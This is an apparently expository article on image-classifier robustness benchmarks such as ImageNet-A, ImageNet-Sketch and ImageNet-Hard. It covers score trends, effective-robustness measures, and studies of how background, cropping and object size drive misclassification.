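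ImageNet-R needs no such adjustment. It has 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes in many media, including paintings, cartoons, toys and photographs of food art. Many of these keep their colour, and toys and sculptures also have real surfaces and shadows. A classifier can therefore do well on ImageNet-R partly by using colour, which doesn't help on ImageNet-Sketch. Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted a sample of 1,000 images into 859 renditions, 22 natural images and 119 ambiguous ones. They counted a tattoo as ambiguous, for example, if much of the hand or back was visible. Volkov and colleagues' method also finds fewer label errors in ImageNet-R, an estimated 456, or 1.5%.

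### Doodles and pencil drawings

A 20-second doodle and a shaded pencil drawing of the same animal both count as sketches, but they test different abilities. The pencil drawing can keep the animal's proportions, the direction of its fur and the shadows on its body, so a classifier that relies on texture may still recognise it. A doodle keeps little more than the few features the person thought of first. Lamb, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *SketchTransfer* that the shape of the ears is often the only clear difference between a doodled cat and a doodled dog.

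Doodles also follow conventions that a classifier could not learn from photographs, so recognising them depends partly on knowing how people draw. Lamb and colleagues cite observations that people in hot countries tend to draw snowmen with two snowballs and those in colder countries with three, and that the direction a drawn chair faces varies by country.

Some doodles may contain too little information to identify. Lamb and colleagues built a nine-class test from Quick Draw, with every doodle reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. A classifier trained on labelled doodles reached 87%. The best method that learned from labelled photographs and unlabelled doodles reached 59%, and guessing would give 11%. Labelled doodles could therefore have added another 28 points. The remaining 13 points are harder to interpret, because the classifier missed them despite having trained on labelled doodles.

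A score on ImageNet-Sketch averages over outlines, shaded drawings and everything in between. Two classifiers with the same score could differ in which kind of drawing they handle well, and nobody has published labels that separate the kinds. Classifiers with similar scores can also get different images right. AlexNet and a version retrained with Wang and colleagues' method scored within about one point of each other, yet there were 2,715 drawings that only one of the two classified correctly.

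The table sets ImageNet-Sketch beside ImageNet-A.

| | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 200 ImageNet classes, chosen to be easy to tell apart | All 1,000 ImageNet classes, including 120 dog breeds |
| Images | 7,500 colour photographs, about 38 per class on average | 50,000 by design and 50,889 as released, about 50 per class, including flipped and rotated copies |
| Selection rule | Two ResNet-50s had to fail on every crop; graduate students then picked clear images | Google had to return the image for "sketch of" plus the class name; the researchers then removed misfits by hand |
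| What varies | Object size, position, surroundings, lighting and partial concealment, in unknown proportions | Colour, texture, background and detail, usually all at once |
| Wrong labels | About 10%, from one volunteer's judgements, with a wide margin of error | About 5.6%, from the agreement of two models, with no full human check |
| What a low score can mean | The classifier shares ResNet-50's mistakes, even if it does well on ordinary photographs | The classifier relies on cues that drawings lack, or the drawing does not show enough to separate similar classes |

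## How have scores changed since 2019, and how is robustness separated from accuracy?

Scores on both test sets rose steeply after 2019, mostly by 2022. ResNet-50 scores 0.21% on ImageNet-A and 22.91% on ImageNet-Sketch. CoCa, an image-text model that Google published in 2022, scores 90.2% and 77.6%. The best zero-shot scores among the 2025 models in the table below are 92.6% and 77.4%.

The rows come from four papers with different test settings. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tests six well-known classifiers with the same procedure. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduces a family of image–text models from Meta and compares it with its rivals. *DINOv3* (2025), also from Meta, presents a model trained on images without labels or captions. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) trains large existing models further on ImageNet and averages the weights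 of the resulting models.

| Model | Setting | Resolution | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | Trained on ImageNet | 224 | 56.16 | 1.75 | 21.10 | 10.05 | Taesiri and colleagues |
| VGG-16 (2014) | Trained on ImageNet | 224 | 71.37 | 2.69 | 26.98 | 16.78 | Taesiri and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 (2015) | Trained on ImageNet | 224 | 69.45 | 1.37 | 32.14 | 19.41 | Taesiri and colleagues |
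| ResNet-50 (2015) | Trained on ImageNet | 224 | 75.75 | 0.21 | 35.39 | 22.91 | Taesiri and colleagues |
| ViT-B/32 (2020) | Trained on ImageNet | 224 | 75.75 | 9.64 | 41.29 | 26.83 | Taesiri and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (2021) | Zero-shot | 224 | 75.03 | 71.28 | 87.74 | 58.23 | Taesiri and colleagues |
| CoCa (2022) | Zero-shot | 576 | 86.3 | 90.2 | 96.5 | 77.6 | *Perception Encoder* |
| BASIC-L soup (2022) | Fine-tuned | 500 | 90.98 | 94.17 | 96.10 | 77.18 | Wortsman and colleagues |
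| DINOv2 g (2023) | Linear probe | 448 | 87.3 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 65.4 | *DINOv3* |
| SigLIP 2 g (2025) | Zero-shot | 384 | 85.0 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 77.4 | *Perception Encoder* |
| SigLIP 2 g (2025) | Linear probe | 512 | 89.1 | 84.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | *DINOv3* |
| Perception Encoder G (2025) | Zero-shot | 448 | 85.4 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 76.5 | *Perception Encoder* |
| Perception Encoder G (2025) | Linear probe | 448 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 71.9 | *DINOv3* |
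| DINOv3 7B (2025) | Linear probe | 512 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 71.3 | *DINOv3* |

All scores are top-1 accuracies in percent, and resolution is the side length of the square input image in pixels. In the first six rows, the models chose among 200 classes on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, and among all 1,000 on ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch. The later rows presumably follow the same usual convention.

The number of classes has a large effect on accuracy, as Guo's versions of the ImageNet-A filter showed. Perception Encoder scores 96.5% on artistic renditions and only 85.4% on ImageNet photographs partly because it chooses among far fewer classes for the renditions, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the renditions are easier to recognize.

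Small differences between papers mean little. AlexNet scores 10.05% on ImageNet-Sketch here, while Wang and colleagues reported 12.04% for it in 2019.

The top scores have barely moved since 2022, especially on sketches. The best ImageNet-A score in Guo's 2026 comparison was in the same range. But the data needed to reach these scores has changed. CoCa relied on JFT-3B, a private Google collection of labelled images, whereas Perception Encoder learned mainly from 5.4 billion publicly available images with captions. *Perception Encoder* reports that its model was the first in over three years to lead on these tests without Google's private data.

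Models that learn without labels or captions have also caught up. *DINOv2* (2023) reports 23.9% on ImageNet-A and 25.5% on ImageNet-Sketch for DINO, an early model of this kind trained on ImageNet's photographs. DINOv3 scores 86.9% and 71.3%, though at a higher resolution.

### Zero-shot, probed and fine-tuned models

Some recent models in the table are not zero-shot. In a linear probe, researchers freeze the image network and train only a final layer, which converts the network's representation into class scores. In fine-tuning, they continue training the whole network. Both methods normally use ImageNet's labelled photographs, so the resulting classifier has learned from the kind of image that the shifted tests are designed to differ from.

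Two models appear in the table both zero-shot and with a linear probe. For Perception Encoder, tested at the same resolution both ways, the probe raises ImageNet accuracy by 3.9 points but lowers accuracy on ImageNet-A by 3.6, on ImageNet-R by 4.3 and on ImageNet-Sketch by 4.6. For SigLIP 2, the probe raises ImageNet accuracy by 4.1 points and lowers accuracy on the other three sets by 4.4 to 5.9. A likely reason is that the probe learns whatever separates the classes in ImageNet photographs, including cues that are missing from drawings or misleading in unusual scenes.

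DINOv3 learned without captions, so its training didn't teach it to match images with class names, and its developers tested it with a probe. Its 86.9% on ImageNet-A should therefore be compared with Perception Encoder's probe score of 89.0%, rather than its zero-shot score of 92.6%.

The highest ImageNet-A score in the table, 94.17%, comes from an appendix to *Model soups*. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned BASIC-L, an image–text model from Google, 20 times with different learning rates and ways of altering the training images. They ranked the 20 versions by accuracy on held-back ImageNet training photographs. Starting with the best, they averaged in the weights of each further version only if this did not reduce accuracy on those photographs. The result is a single network that takes no more computation to run than one of the 20 versions. They did not use ImageNet-A to choose which versions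 to average.

Averaging added only about one point to the score, since the best single version already reached 93.13%. Fine-tuning and the higher resolution of 500 together added more, raising the score 7.5 points from the 85.6% that BASIC-L scores zero-shot at a resolution of 224. In the paper's main experiment, a soup made from a different model, ViT-G/14, scored 92.67%.

It is unclear how much each contributed to that gain. The probe results suggest that training on ImageNet labels can lower ImageNet-A scores, but fine-tuning changes far more of the network than a probe does. Resolution probably helped, since objects in ImageNet-A tend to be small. EVA 18B, another image–text model in the tests reported in *Perception Encoder*, scored 87.3% on ImageNet-A at a resolution of 224 and 88.9% at 336, while its ImageNet-Sketch score fell from 74.7% to 74.3%. The BASIC-L soup also gained much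 more over the zero-shot model on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-Sketch, where its score rose by only about one point.

A classifier that scores 94.17% on ImageNet-A misclassifies about 437 photographs. That is close to Volkov and colleagues' estimate of the number of wrong labels, so differences of a point or two between such scores may mean little. The score is also above the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for their graduate students. Scores on ImageNet-Sketch have more room to improve, because wrong labels explain only part of the gap between 77% and 100%.

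A zero-shot score can still benefit from ImageNet if the model's developers used it at an earlier stage, such as selecting training data. *SigLIP 2* (2025) notes that the developers of DFN, a rival model, selected its training data with a network fine-tuned on ImageNet and two other common benchmarks. DFN scores 84.3% on ImageNet, about a point more than InternVL-C, but 79.6% on ImageNet-A, about four points less. The data selection may not be the cause of this pattern, because the two models also differ in size and resolution.

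### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models, such as GPT-5.4, accept images alongside text and reply in words rather than with a score for each class. A tester therefore has to list the class names in the question or match a free-form reply to one of them, and this choice can affect the result.

Volkov and colleagues' search for wrong labels gives a rough minimum for GPT-5.4's accuracy. On ImageNet-A, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g both gave the dataset's label for about 3,017 photographs, so GPT-5.4's accuracy is at least 40%. The same calculation gives at least 56% on ImageNet-Sketch. Its actual scores are probably higher, because it may also have been right on images where the two models disagreed. These minimums are too loose to rank GPT-5.4 against the models in the table.

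Guo's label audit with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol does not give a score either, because a model may accept a label that it would not have produced itself.

### Effective robustness

A new classifier may do better on sketches just because it is better at recognising objects in general. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

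To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues first worked out what shifted accuracy to expect from a model's ordinary accuracy. They used 78 models trained on ImageNet without special measures to make them robust. Effective robustness, $\rho$, is the amount by which a model $f$ exceeds this expectation:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

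The function $\beta$ is the prediction. It comes from a straight line fitted to the baseline models after a logit transformation of their accuracies:

$$\mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}, \qquad \mathrm{logit}\big(\beta(x)\big) = w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b$$

The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. A rise from 50% to 60% counts as much as a rise from 90% to about 93%. For many test sets, plotting shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy on this scale gives nearly a straight line.

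The five ImageNet-trained classifiers in the table are too few for a reliable line, but they are enough to show the calculation. A least-squares fit to their ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch scores gives $w \approx 1.19$ and $b \approx -2.50$. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy of 75.03% has a logit of 1.10, so the prediction is

$$1.19 \times 1.10 - 2.50 \approx -1.19,$$

which converts back to an accuracy of about 23%. CLIP actually scores 58.23%, so its effective robustness on sketches is about 35 points. ResNet-50 has nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 75.75%, and scores 22.91% on sketches, about one point below the line.

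The same line can be used to estimate how much of the progress since ResNet-50 comes from higher ImageNet accuracy. It predicts a sketch score of about 40% for a model with Perception Encoder's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of 85.4%, but Perception Encoder scores 76.5%. Higher ImageNet accuracy would account for about 17 of the 54 points between ResNet-50 and Perception Encoder, and the rest is effective robustness. This split is approximate because it extends the line well beyond the models that define it.

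A single line does not fit the ImageNet-A scores because filtering creates a bend at ResNet-50's accuracy. CLIP can still be compared with a model that has a similar ImageNet score. ViT-B/32 suits this comparison better than ResNet-50 because it has the same ImageNet accuracy and was not used in the filtering. It scores 9.64% on ImageNet-A, while CLIP scores 71.28%.

That gap of about 62 points may not come entirely from CLIP's training. CLIP ViT-L/14 is a larger network, and it cuts the image into patches 14 pixels wide, compared with 32 for ViT-B/32. At a resolution of 224×224 pixels, this gives 256 patches instead of 49, which could help with small objects.

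Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, addressed this problem by comparing models with the same network design but different training. They averaged accuracy over five shifted test sets, including ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. For each of the five designs, zero-shot CLIP models were the most robust. Fine-tuning them on ImageNet reduced this advantage but usually did not remove it. Networks trained only on ImageNet labels had no effective robustness and typically lost more than half their accuracy on the shifted sets. They could not successfully train ViT-L/14, the design in the table, from scratch on ImageNet, so that comparison is missing.

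Crabbé and colleagues also used a simpler measure, the share of ImageNet accuracy that a model keeps on the shifted images. On ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP ViT-L/14 keeps 78% of its accuracy (58.23 divided by 75.03), and ResNet-50 keeps 30%. This measure needs no baseline models, but it does not account for how the expected share changes as models become more accurate.

Effective robustness on one test does not guarantee it on another. *Perception Encoder* reports zero-shot scores at a resolution of 224 for the smallest versions of Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2, which each have 0.1 billion parameters. Their ImageNet accuracies are almost equal, at 78.4% and 78.2%. Perception Encoder is 7.4 points better on ImageNet-A, but SigLIP 2 is 2.8 points better on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.0 points better on ImageNet-R.

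A training method can also give a model positive effective robustness while making it less accurate on both tests. If the method lowers ordinary accuracy a lot and shifted accuracy only a little, the model may still lie above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model without the method. On a test for mistakes among similar video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so ordinary training would have given higher accuracy on those frames.

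### A different reference for CLIP

Effective robustness uses ImageNet accuracy to measure how well a model does on familiar images. This is reasonable for models trained on ImageNet, but CLIP learned from other images. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of reference can create an apparent advantage in robustness.

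Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million images with accompanying text. The shifted test was ImageNetV2, the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues built. When they predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models did better than expected. Shi and colleagues then built a second reference test from YFCC images, using the accompanying text to assign ImageNet classes automatically. When they predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy from accuracy on this test instead, the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust.

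The reversal happens because each group of models is at a disadvantage on the other's reference test. A CLIP model trained on YFCC scores relatively low on ImageNet because ImageNet's photographs differ somewhat from its training data. That low score lowers the model's predicted score on the shifted test, which its actual score then exceeds. Models trained on ImageNet benefit in the same way when YFCC is the reference.

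Shi and colleagues' solution is to predict from both reference accuracies, $x$ and $y$, at once:

$$\mathrm{logit}\big(\beta(x,y)\big) = w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b$$

With two reference test sets, the line becomes a plane, and effective robustness is a model's distance above or below it in percentage points. This was calculated for ImageNet paired with YFCC and for ImageNet paired with LAION, a larger collection of captioned web images, 15 million of which were used in the paper's own training runs. The LAION pairing changed the results for sketches most. With ImageNet alone as the reference, the LAION models had an average effective robustness of 8.7 points on ImageNet-Sketch. With both references, the average was −1.1 points. The plane also predicted accuracy better, explaining 94% of the variation in the models' transformed sketch scores, compared with 28% for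 the line.

Some of this agreement was to be expected, because the LAION models were among those used to fit the plane. Shi and colleagues found stronger evidence in models outside the fit, which were larger CLIP models that others had trained on LAION. These models' effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 38.9 points with one reference to −1.3 with two. On ImageNet-R it fell from 39.8 to 7.5, so some of the advantage remained.

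CLIP ViT-L/14 and ResNet-50 have about the same accuracy on ImageNet, but CLIP recognises far more sketches. Someone choosing a classifier for drawings can rely on that difference. It doesn't necessarily show that CLIP has learned a more general way of recognising objects, one that holds up better on any unfamiliar image. A model's accuracy on images like its own training data may predict its sketch score equally well whether it learned from ImageNet or from captioned web images.

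Shi and colleagues' correction may also remove part of the effect being measured. If LAION contains many drawings, accuracy on a LAION test set already reflects some skill with drawings, so adjusting for that accuracy cancels the advantage CLIP gained from training on them. That would fit the view that CLIP's robustness comes from its data, but it would not show that CLIP is no better at sketches. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the shifted test sets may be more familiar to models trained on large web collections than to standard classifiers.

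The method also requires a test set that matches each model's training data. OpenAI has not released the training data for its original CLIP models, so Shi and colleagues' results do not directly cover the CLIP model in the table. They also left out ImageNet-A, because filtering makes its scores behave differently. Crabbé and colleagues knew of the objection but kept ImageNet as their only reference, because they wanted to know what distinguishes models that keep their accuracy when the images differ from ImageNet's.

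## Why do ordinary photographs fool image classifiers?

While building ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of photographs that had fooled their filter networks and described the recurring mistakes. Classifiers seemed to apply some classes too broadly. They labelled metal objects as sundials, thin lines spreading from a point as harvestmen (long-legged relatives of spiders), bicycles and circles as tricycles, and keyboards and calculators as digital clocks. Other mistakes seemed to come from colour or texture.

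In many cases, classifiers seemed to treat an object's usual surroundings as evidence of the object itself. They associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, wood with nails, snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. Each training image has one label, which doesn't indicate which part of the image it describes, so a feeder can become a spurious cue for "hummingbird" just as grass can for "cow".

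Hendrycks and colleagues arrived at these descriptions by inspecting images, and did not count how often each kind of mistake occurred. They also looked only at failures, and the snowy photographs that a classifier got wrong don't show how many others it got right. One example does show that colour mattered, because a classifier that had labelled a picture "banana" with high confidence gave the correct label once the researchers changed the picture's colours.

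### Which parts of a photograph drive the errors?

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, investigated the background more systematically by comparing ImageNet-A with ImageNet, starting with stingrays and red foxes. They concluded that ImageNet-A's backgrounds were larger, more cluttered and more unusual. Its foxes took up much less of the picture, and some of its stingrays lay on the shore instead of swimming. Taesiri and colleagues later supported the point about clutter by running an object detector with a vocabulary of 1,203 object names on both datasets. It found more objects per image in ImageNet-A.

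To see which regions led to a wrong answer, Li and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method for drawing a heatmap of the regions that raised a network's score for a chosen class. The last convolutional layer of a network outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned pattern is present in each part of the image. Grad-CAM first calculates how much the raw score $z_k$ of class $k$ would rise if feature map $A^m$ became slightly stronger, averaged over its $N$ positions:

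$$\alpha_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial A^m_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the maps using these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$H_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_m \alpha_m A^m_{ij}\Big)$$

Stretched over the photograph, $H$ shows where the evidence for class $k$ came from.

Li and colleagues applied this method to ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50, using 100 random ImageNet-A photographs. The network classified six of them correctly. In about 70% of the errors, the region highlighted for the predicted class did not overlap the labelled object, as judged by eye. The network classified a stingray as a volcano with 87.8% confidence, and the region around the stingray contributed strongly to that prediction. It labelled a garter snake on stony ground "stone wall" and a lynx on a wooden bridge "park bench". The heatmap for the correct class often did highlight the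 animal, so the network had apparently found some evidence for the right answer but stronger evidence for another class.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the heatmap is coarse. Each cell covers about 32 by 32 pixels of a standard 224-pixel input, and roughly 13% of the objects in ImageNet-A are smaller than that. Second, some of these answers reasonably describe something in the picture. Volkov and colleagues note that an ImageNet label usually reflects the search query that found the image, and often doesn't name the most prominent object. ImageNet-A's labels come from users' tags, which can have the same problem. A network that answers "stone wall" may have failed to recognise the snake, or it may have recognised it but ranked the stone wall higher.

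### What happens when the background is removed?

A more direct test is to remove the background and see whether the classifier's label changes. Li and colleagues first did this with an object detector, Faster R-CNN, which proposes boxes that might contain an object and then classifies the contents of each one. To use it as a classifier, they took the label of its most confident box. They also asked ten volunteers to draw a box around the labelled object in each ImageNet-A photograph, and ran ordinary classifiers on the cropped pictures.

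| Network | Whole photograph | Whole photograph at 800×600 | Detector built on the network | Cropped by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 3.91 | 10.23 | 25.17 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85 | 7.43 | 22.31 | 34.80 |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.17 | 15.32 | 22.17 | 38.03 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09 | – | 45.74 | 49.29 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7 | – | 53.95 | 59.63 |

These are top-1 accuracies in percent. The first column uses 600×600-pixel images for EfficientNet-B7 and 224×224 for the smaller networks. "SE" marks an added module that reweights the feature maps, and AdvProp is a training method that adds adversarial examples to the training images.

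The detector built on ResNeXt-101 beats the plain classifier by 16.5 points, but it also receives larger images, has trained on ImageNet photographs of ImageNet-A's 200 classes with boxes drawn around the objects, and finds the object before naming it. Li and colleagues tested the effect of image size by training the plain classifier further on 800×600 images, which added only 1.6 points. They did not separate the effects of the other two differences. Training with boxes teaches a network which part of a picture each label refers to, so part of the remaining 14.9 points may come from better training rather than from locating the object in the test photograph.

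The EfficientNet-B7 comparison is cleaner because that network had no training with boxes. Li and colleagues lacked the resources to train a detector around so large a network, so they took the 20 most promising boxes from the ResNeXt-101 detector, ran the unchanged EfficientNet-B7 on each, and kept its most confident answer. The gain of 7.7 points therefore comes from seeing the right part of the picture, enlarged.

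Cropping by hand helped more than the detectors did, since people who know the label can place the boxes more accurately. The volunteers left out 127 photographs, 1.7% of the dataset, that showed objects from several classes or that they could not recognise even with the label. For example, one "ambulance" picture contained no ambulance. Guo's volunteer judged roughly 10% of labels wrong. The share left out here was probably lower because Li and colleagues' volunteers were placing boxes, not checking definitions.

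Cropping a picture removes background, but resizing the crop for the network also enlarges the object. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues gave ResNet-50 crops in which the object stayed about the same size as in the original input. Accuracy rose from 0% to 16.94%, and enlarging all the crops to 224×224 raised it to 25.17%. On these figures, removing the background contributed about 17 percentage points and enlarging the object about 8.

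The split is only approximate. ResNet-50's accuracy starts at zero because the filter kept only photographs it misclassified, so almost any change to them can only raise it. Networks trained on 224-pixel images also handle very small inputs badly, which would make removing the background look less useful than it is. A cleaner experiment would vary size and background separately for the same object. *Corner Cases* (2025) comes closer by resizing objects within ImageNet photographs and filling in the gaps with software, but the filled-in backgrounds still contain cues to their original class.

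Many of the objects are also small. In 3,020 of the 7,373 cropped photographs (41%), the longer side of the volunteers' box around the object is at most a quarter of the image's side, so the box covers at most a sixteenth of the picture.

### How well do people do on the cropped photographs?

Li and colleagues used the boxes to build a second test set, ImageNet-A-Plus, in which background should matter less. They removed photographs whose object was extremely small and those that ResNet-50 recognised after cropping. They then trimmed the remaining 3,286 so that the object filled about as much of the picture as is usual for its class in ImageNet, such as 68% for a red fox and 12% for a volleyball. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp scored 49.57% on the trimmed photographs and 35.48% on the untrimmed versions. Some of the remaining errors resemble those Hendrycks and colleagues described. For example,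 ResNet-50 labelled a monarch butterfly under gauze as an apron.

For the human test, four people aged 20 to 24 studied three training images of each class. To continue, they had to classify at least 90% of 200 ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, and two failed. The other two classified 600 images from ImageNet-A-Plus and got 79.5% and 76.7% right. They could look back at the training images but rarely did.

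The two people beat the best classifier in the paper by 27 to 30 points. However, they were the better half of a very small group, and even they scored well below the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people on the full ImageNet-A. The second round of filtering probably explains some of that shortfall, because it would tend to remove easy images and keep wrong labels. At least one of the two was right on 553 of the 600 images. Networks also did worse on the images that people found harder. The human advantage applies to the ImageNet-trained classifiers of 2021, and later models have passed 90% on the full ImageNet-A.

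### 324 ways to frame a photograph

Li and colleagues needed people or a trained detector to find the object. Taesiri and colleagues instead tried many framings of each picture without knowing where the object was. They resized each picture to 36 sizes, with the shorter side ranging from 10 to 1,024 pixels, and at each size cut out a 224×224 square at nine positions in a three-by-three grid, which gave 324 versions of each picture.

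Enlarging the ImageNet-A photographs and keeping only the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. (The same paper elsewhere gives the starting figure as 0.21%, a difference of nine photographs.) The researchers did not retrain any network, and they treated every photograph the same way. Some increase was likely because the filter had set ResNet-50's score to almost zero, but that explains only a small part of the increase. When the researchers instead shrank the photographs and took the most confident answer from many crops, ResNet-50 reached only 2.79%.

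Taesiri and colleagues also counted a photograph as correct if the classifier labeled any of its crops correctly. By this measure, ResNet-50 reached 55.68% on ImageNet-A with the 36 most useful crops and 66.68% with all 324. These scores are upper bounds on what better framing could achieve, because the classifier gives many different answers for the crops of one photograph, and picking the right one requires already knowing the label. Taking the most confident answer from the enlarged crops, which requires no label, gives ResNet-50 16.11%.

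More attempts also give chance more opportunities. A guesser who names 36 different classes out of 200 includes the correct one

$$\frac{36}{200} = 18\%$$

of the time. With 324 attempts it can name all 200 classes and is certain to include the correct one, so the random baseline is 100%. Even a guesser that sometimes repeats itself would succeed on about 80% of the photographs, because $1-(199/200)^{324} \approx 0.80$. ResNet-50 does worse than either because overlapping crops often produce the same wrong answer. The 324-crop result therefore says little about ImageNet-A, whereas 55.68% against 18% is clearly better than chance. The researchers did choose the 36 crops using the labels, but they used the same 36 for all 7,500 photographs, which limits how much luck this could add.

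Guo measured how lenient this kind of scoring is by trying all 324 crops on ImageNet validation images that ResNet-50 had misclassified in an ordinary test. At least one crop produced the label for 90% of the images whose label was correct. The same was true for 78% of the images whose label was wrong, presumably because part of the scene resembled the named object. A crop that yields the expected label is therefore weak evidence that the network recognised the object.

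Taesiri and colleagues suggest that much of the progress in image classification may come from networks getting better at focusing on the right region, and less from better descriptions of what is there. Consistent with this, using the best of 324 crops raises AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet from 56.16% to 90.03%, although Guo's result indicates how generous this scoring is. ImageNet-A is harder to explain this way. With the best 36 crops for each network, AlexNet reaches 31.37% and CLIP 97.16%, so a large gap remains even when the framing is chosen to suit each network. Taesiri and colleagues accept that such images also require better features.

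CLIP also responds differently to zooming. Enlarging the centre of ImageNet-A photographs helped all the ImageNet-trained networks in the study, but CLIP's accuracy fell whether the researchers zoomed in or out. CLIP may already focus on the relevant region without zooming, or it may need some background to identify an object. A test on ordinary ImageNet photographs supports the first explanation. When Taesiri and colleagues masked everything outside the object's box, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.75% to 68.02%, while CLIP's fell by only about half a percentage point. Those objects are mostly larger, though, and background may be more useful when the object is tiny. When Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet, they stopped asking annotators to mark objects only a few dozen pixels across, because even people needed context to recognise them.

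### Centre bias and claims of progress

Crop position strongly affects accuracy on ImageNet-A. Taesiri and colleagues calculated ResNet-50's upper-bound accuracy separately for each of nine crop positions, allowing a range of zoom levels at each. Accuracy was about 25 points higher at the centre than at the worst position. The gap was about 23 points on ObjectNet, a test set of household objects photographed from unusual angles and in unusual places, but only 1 to 5 points on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

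For ObjectNet, Taesiri and colleagues point to the tall, narrow format of phone photographs. For ImageNet-A, a likely cause is that people usually centre a dragonfly when they photograph it. Many ImageNet objects are also centred, but they are often so large that an off-centre crop still contains much of them. If a dragonfly covers a twentieth of the picture, most off-centre crops will miss it entirely.

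A network could therefore improve on ImageNet-A by giving more weight to the middle of the picture or by handling small objects better, without getting better at recognising unusual poses or partly hidden animals. In Taesiri and colleagues' study, a standard ViT-B/32 that took its most confident answer from many enlarged crops scored 24.69%, slightly above the 24.1% that Robust ViT, a transformer trained for robustness, had scored. A new training method's gain on ImageNet-A is hard to interpret without such a comparison.

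### ImageNet-Hard

Taesiri and colleagues then built ImageNet-Hard, a test that better framing alone should not solve. They ran CLIP ViT-L/14 on images from seven ImageNet-style sources, including ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, and kept the 13,925 it misclassified in all 324 versions. They removed 295 that made no sense, such as a completely black picture labelled "great white shark". Students then checked 3,133 doubtful labels, and the researchers removed another 2,280 images as a result. Finally, they dropped 370 images from classes that are nearly synonymous, such as "tub" and "bathtub". The remaining 10,980 images form a 1,000-class test.

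CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 1.86% on ImageNet-Hard, as expected from the selection rule, and ResNet-50 scores 14.74%. The best result in the original paper was 39.00%, from EfficientNet-L2 on 800×800 images, which was also the top score on Taesiri and colleagues' dataset page in 2024. Guo's more recent comparison of 103 classifiers covers only the half of the benchmark that comes from ImageNet, on which the best classifier scored 62.5%.

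That is close to the most a classifier could score by recognising objects correctly. Guo found that 32% of the images in this half have no correct label among the accepted answers, and he estimates that about 36% of all labels in ImageNet-Hard are wrong. Taesiri and colleagues had estimated 14.7% from a manual inspection. When Guo accepted only classes that annotators had found in each picture, and left out pictures where they had found none, the same classifier scored 65.3%. Some answers that were wrong under the original labels now counted as correct, but others no longer counted because they named objects that were not in the picture.

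### How much of the failure is due to framing?

The hand-cropped pictures give the best estimate, because they show the object at a good size and were cropped without using the classifier's answers. Cropping reduced the number of errors by 18% to 31% for the networks in the table. The best of them, EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, still misclassified about 40% of the crops. Even if a tenth of the labels are wrong, in about 30% of the photographs the network failed to recognise a correctly labelled object that filled most of the frame.

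This effect is smaller than the heatmaps seem to imply. The highlighted region was off the object in about 70% of ResNeXt-50's errors, but the network's accuracy on the cropped photographs was only 29.42%. So in at least half of the cases where the background had apparently caused the error, cropping out most of the background did not correct it. The background may have determined which wrong answer the network gave, while something about the object prevented it from giving the right one.

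Enlarging the input helps ResNet-50 much more when the object is small. In the 2,140 photographs where the object's longer side spanned more than half the picture, ResNet-50 recognised only 11.92% of the objects after cropping, and doubling the input size raised this to just 13.83%. Where the longer side spanned between an eighth and a quarter of the picture, the same doubling raised accuracy from 19.71% to 37.61%. The filter explains this difference, because ResNet-50 can miss a small object simply because of its size, but a photograph with a large object passed the filter only if something else caused the error, such as an unusual pose, poor lighting, partial concealment or a wrong label.

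A model can also get many of these photographs right without better framing. CLIP scores 71.28% on ImageNet-A from a single standard view of each photograph. No network in Li and colleagues' tests scored that high with hand-drawn boxes, and ViT-B/32 reaches only 68.43% even when the best of 36 crops is chosen using the correct label.

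## Why do sketches fool image classifiers?

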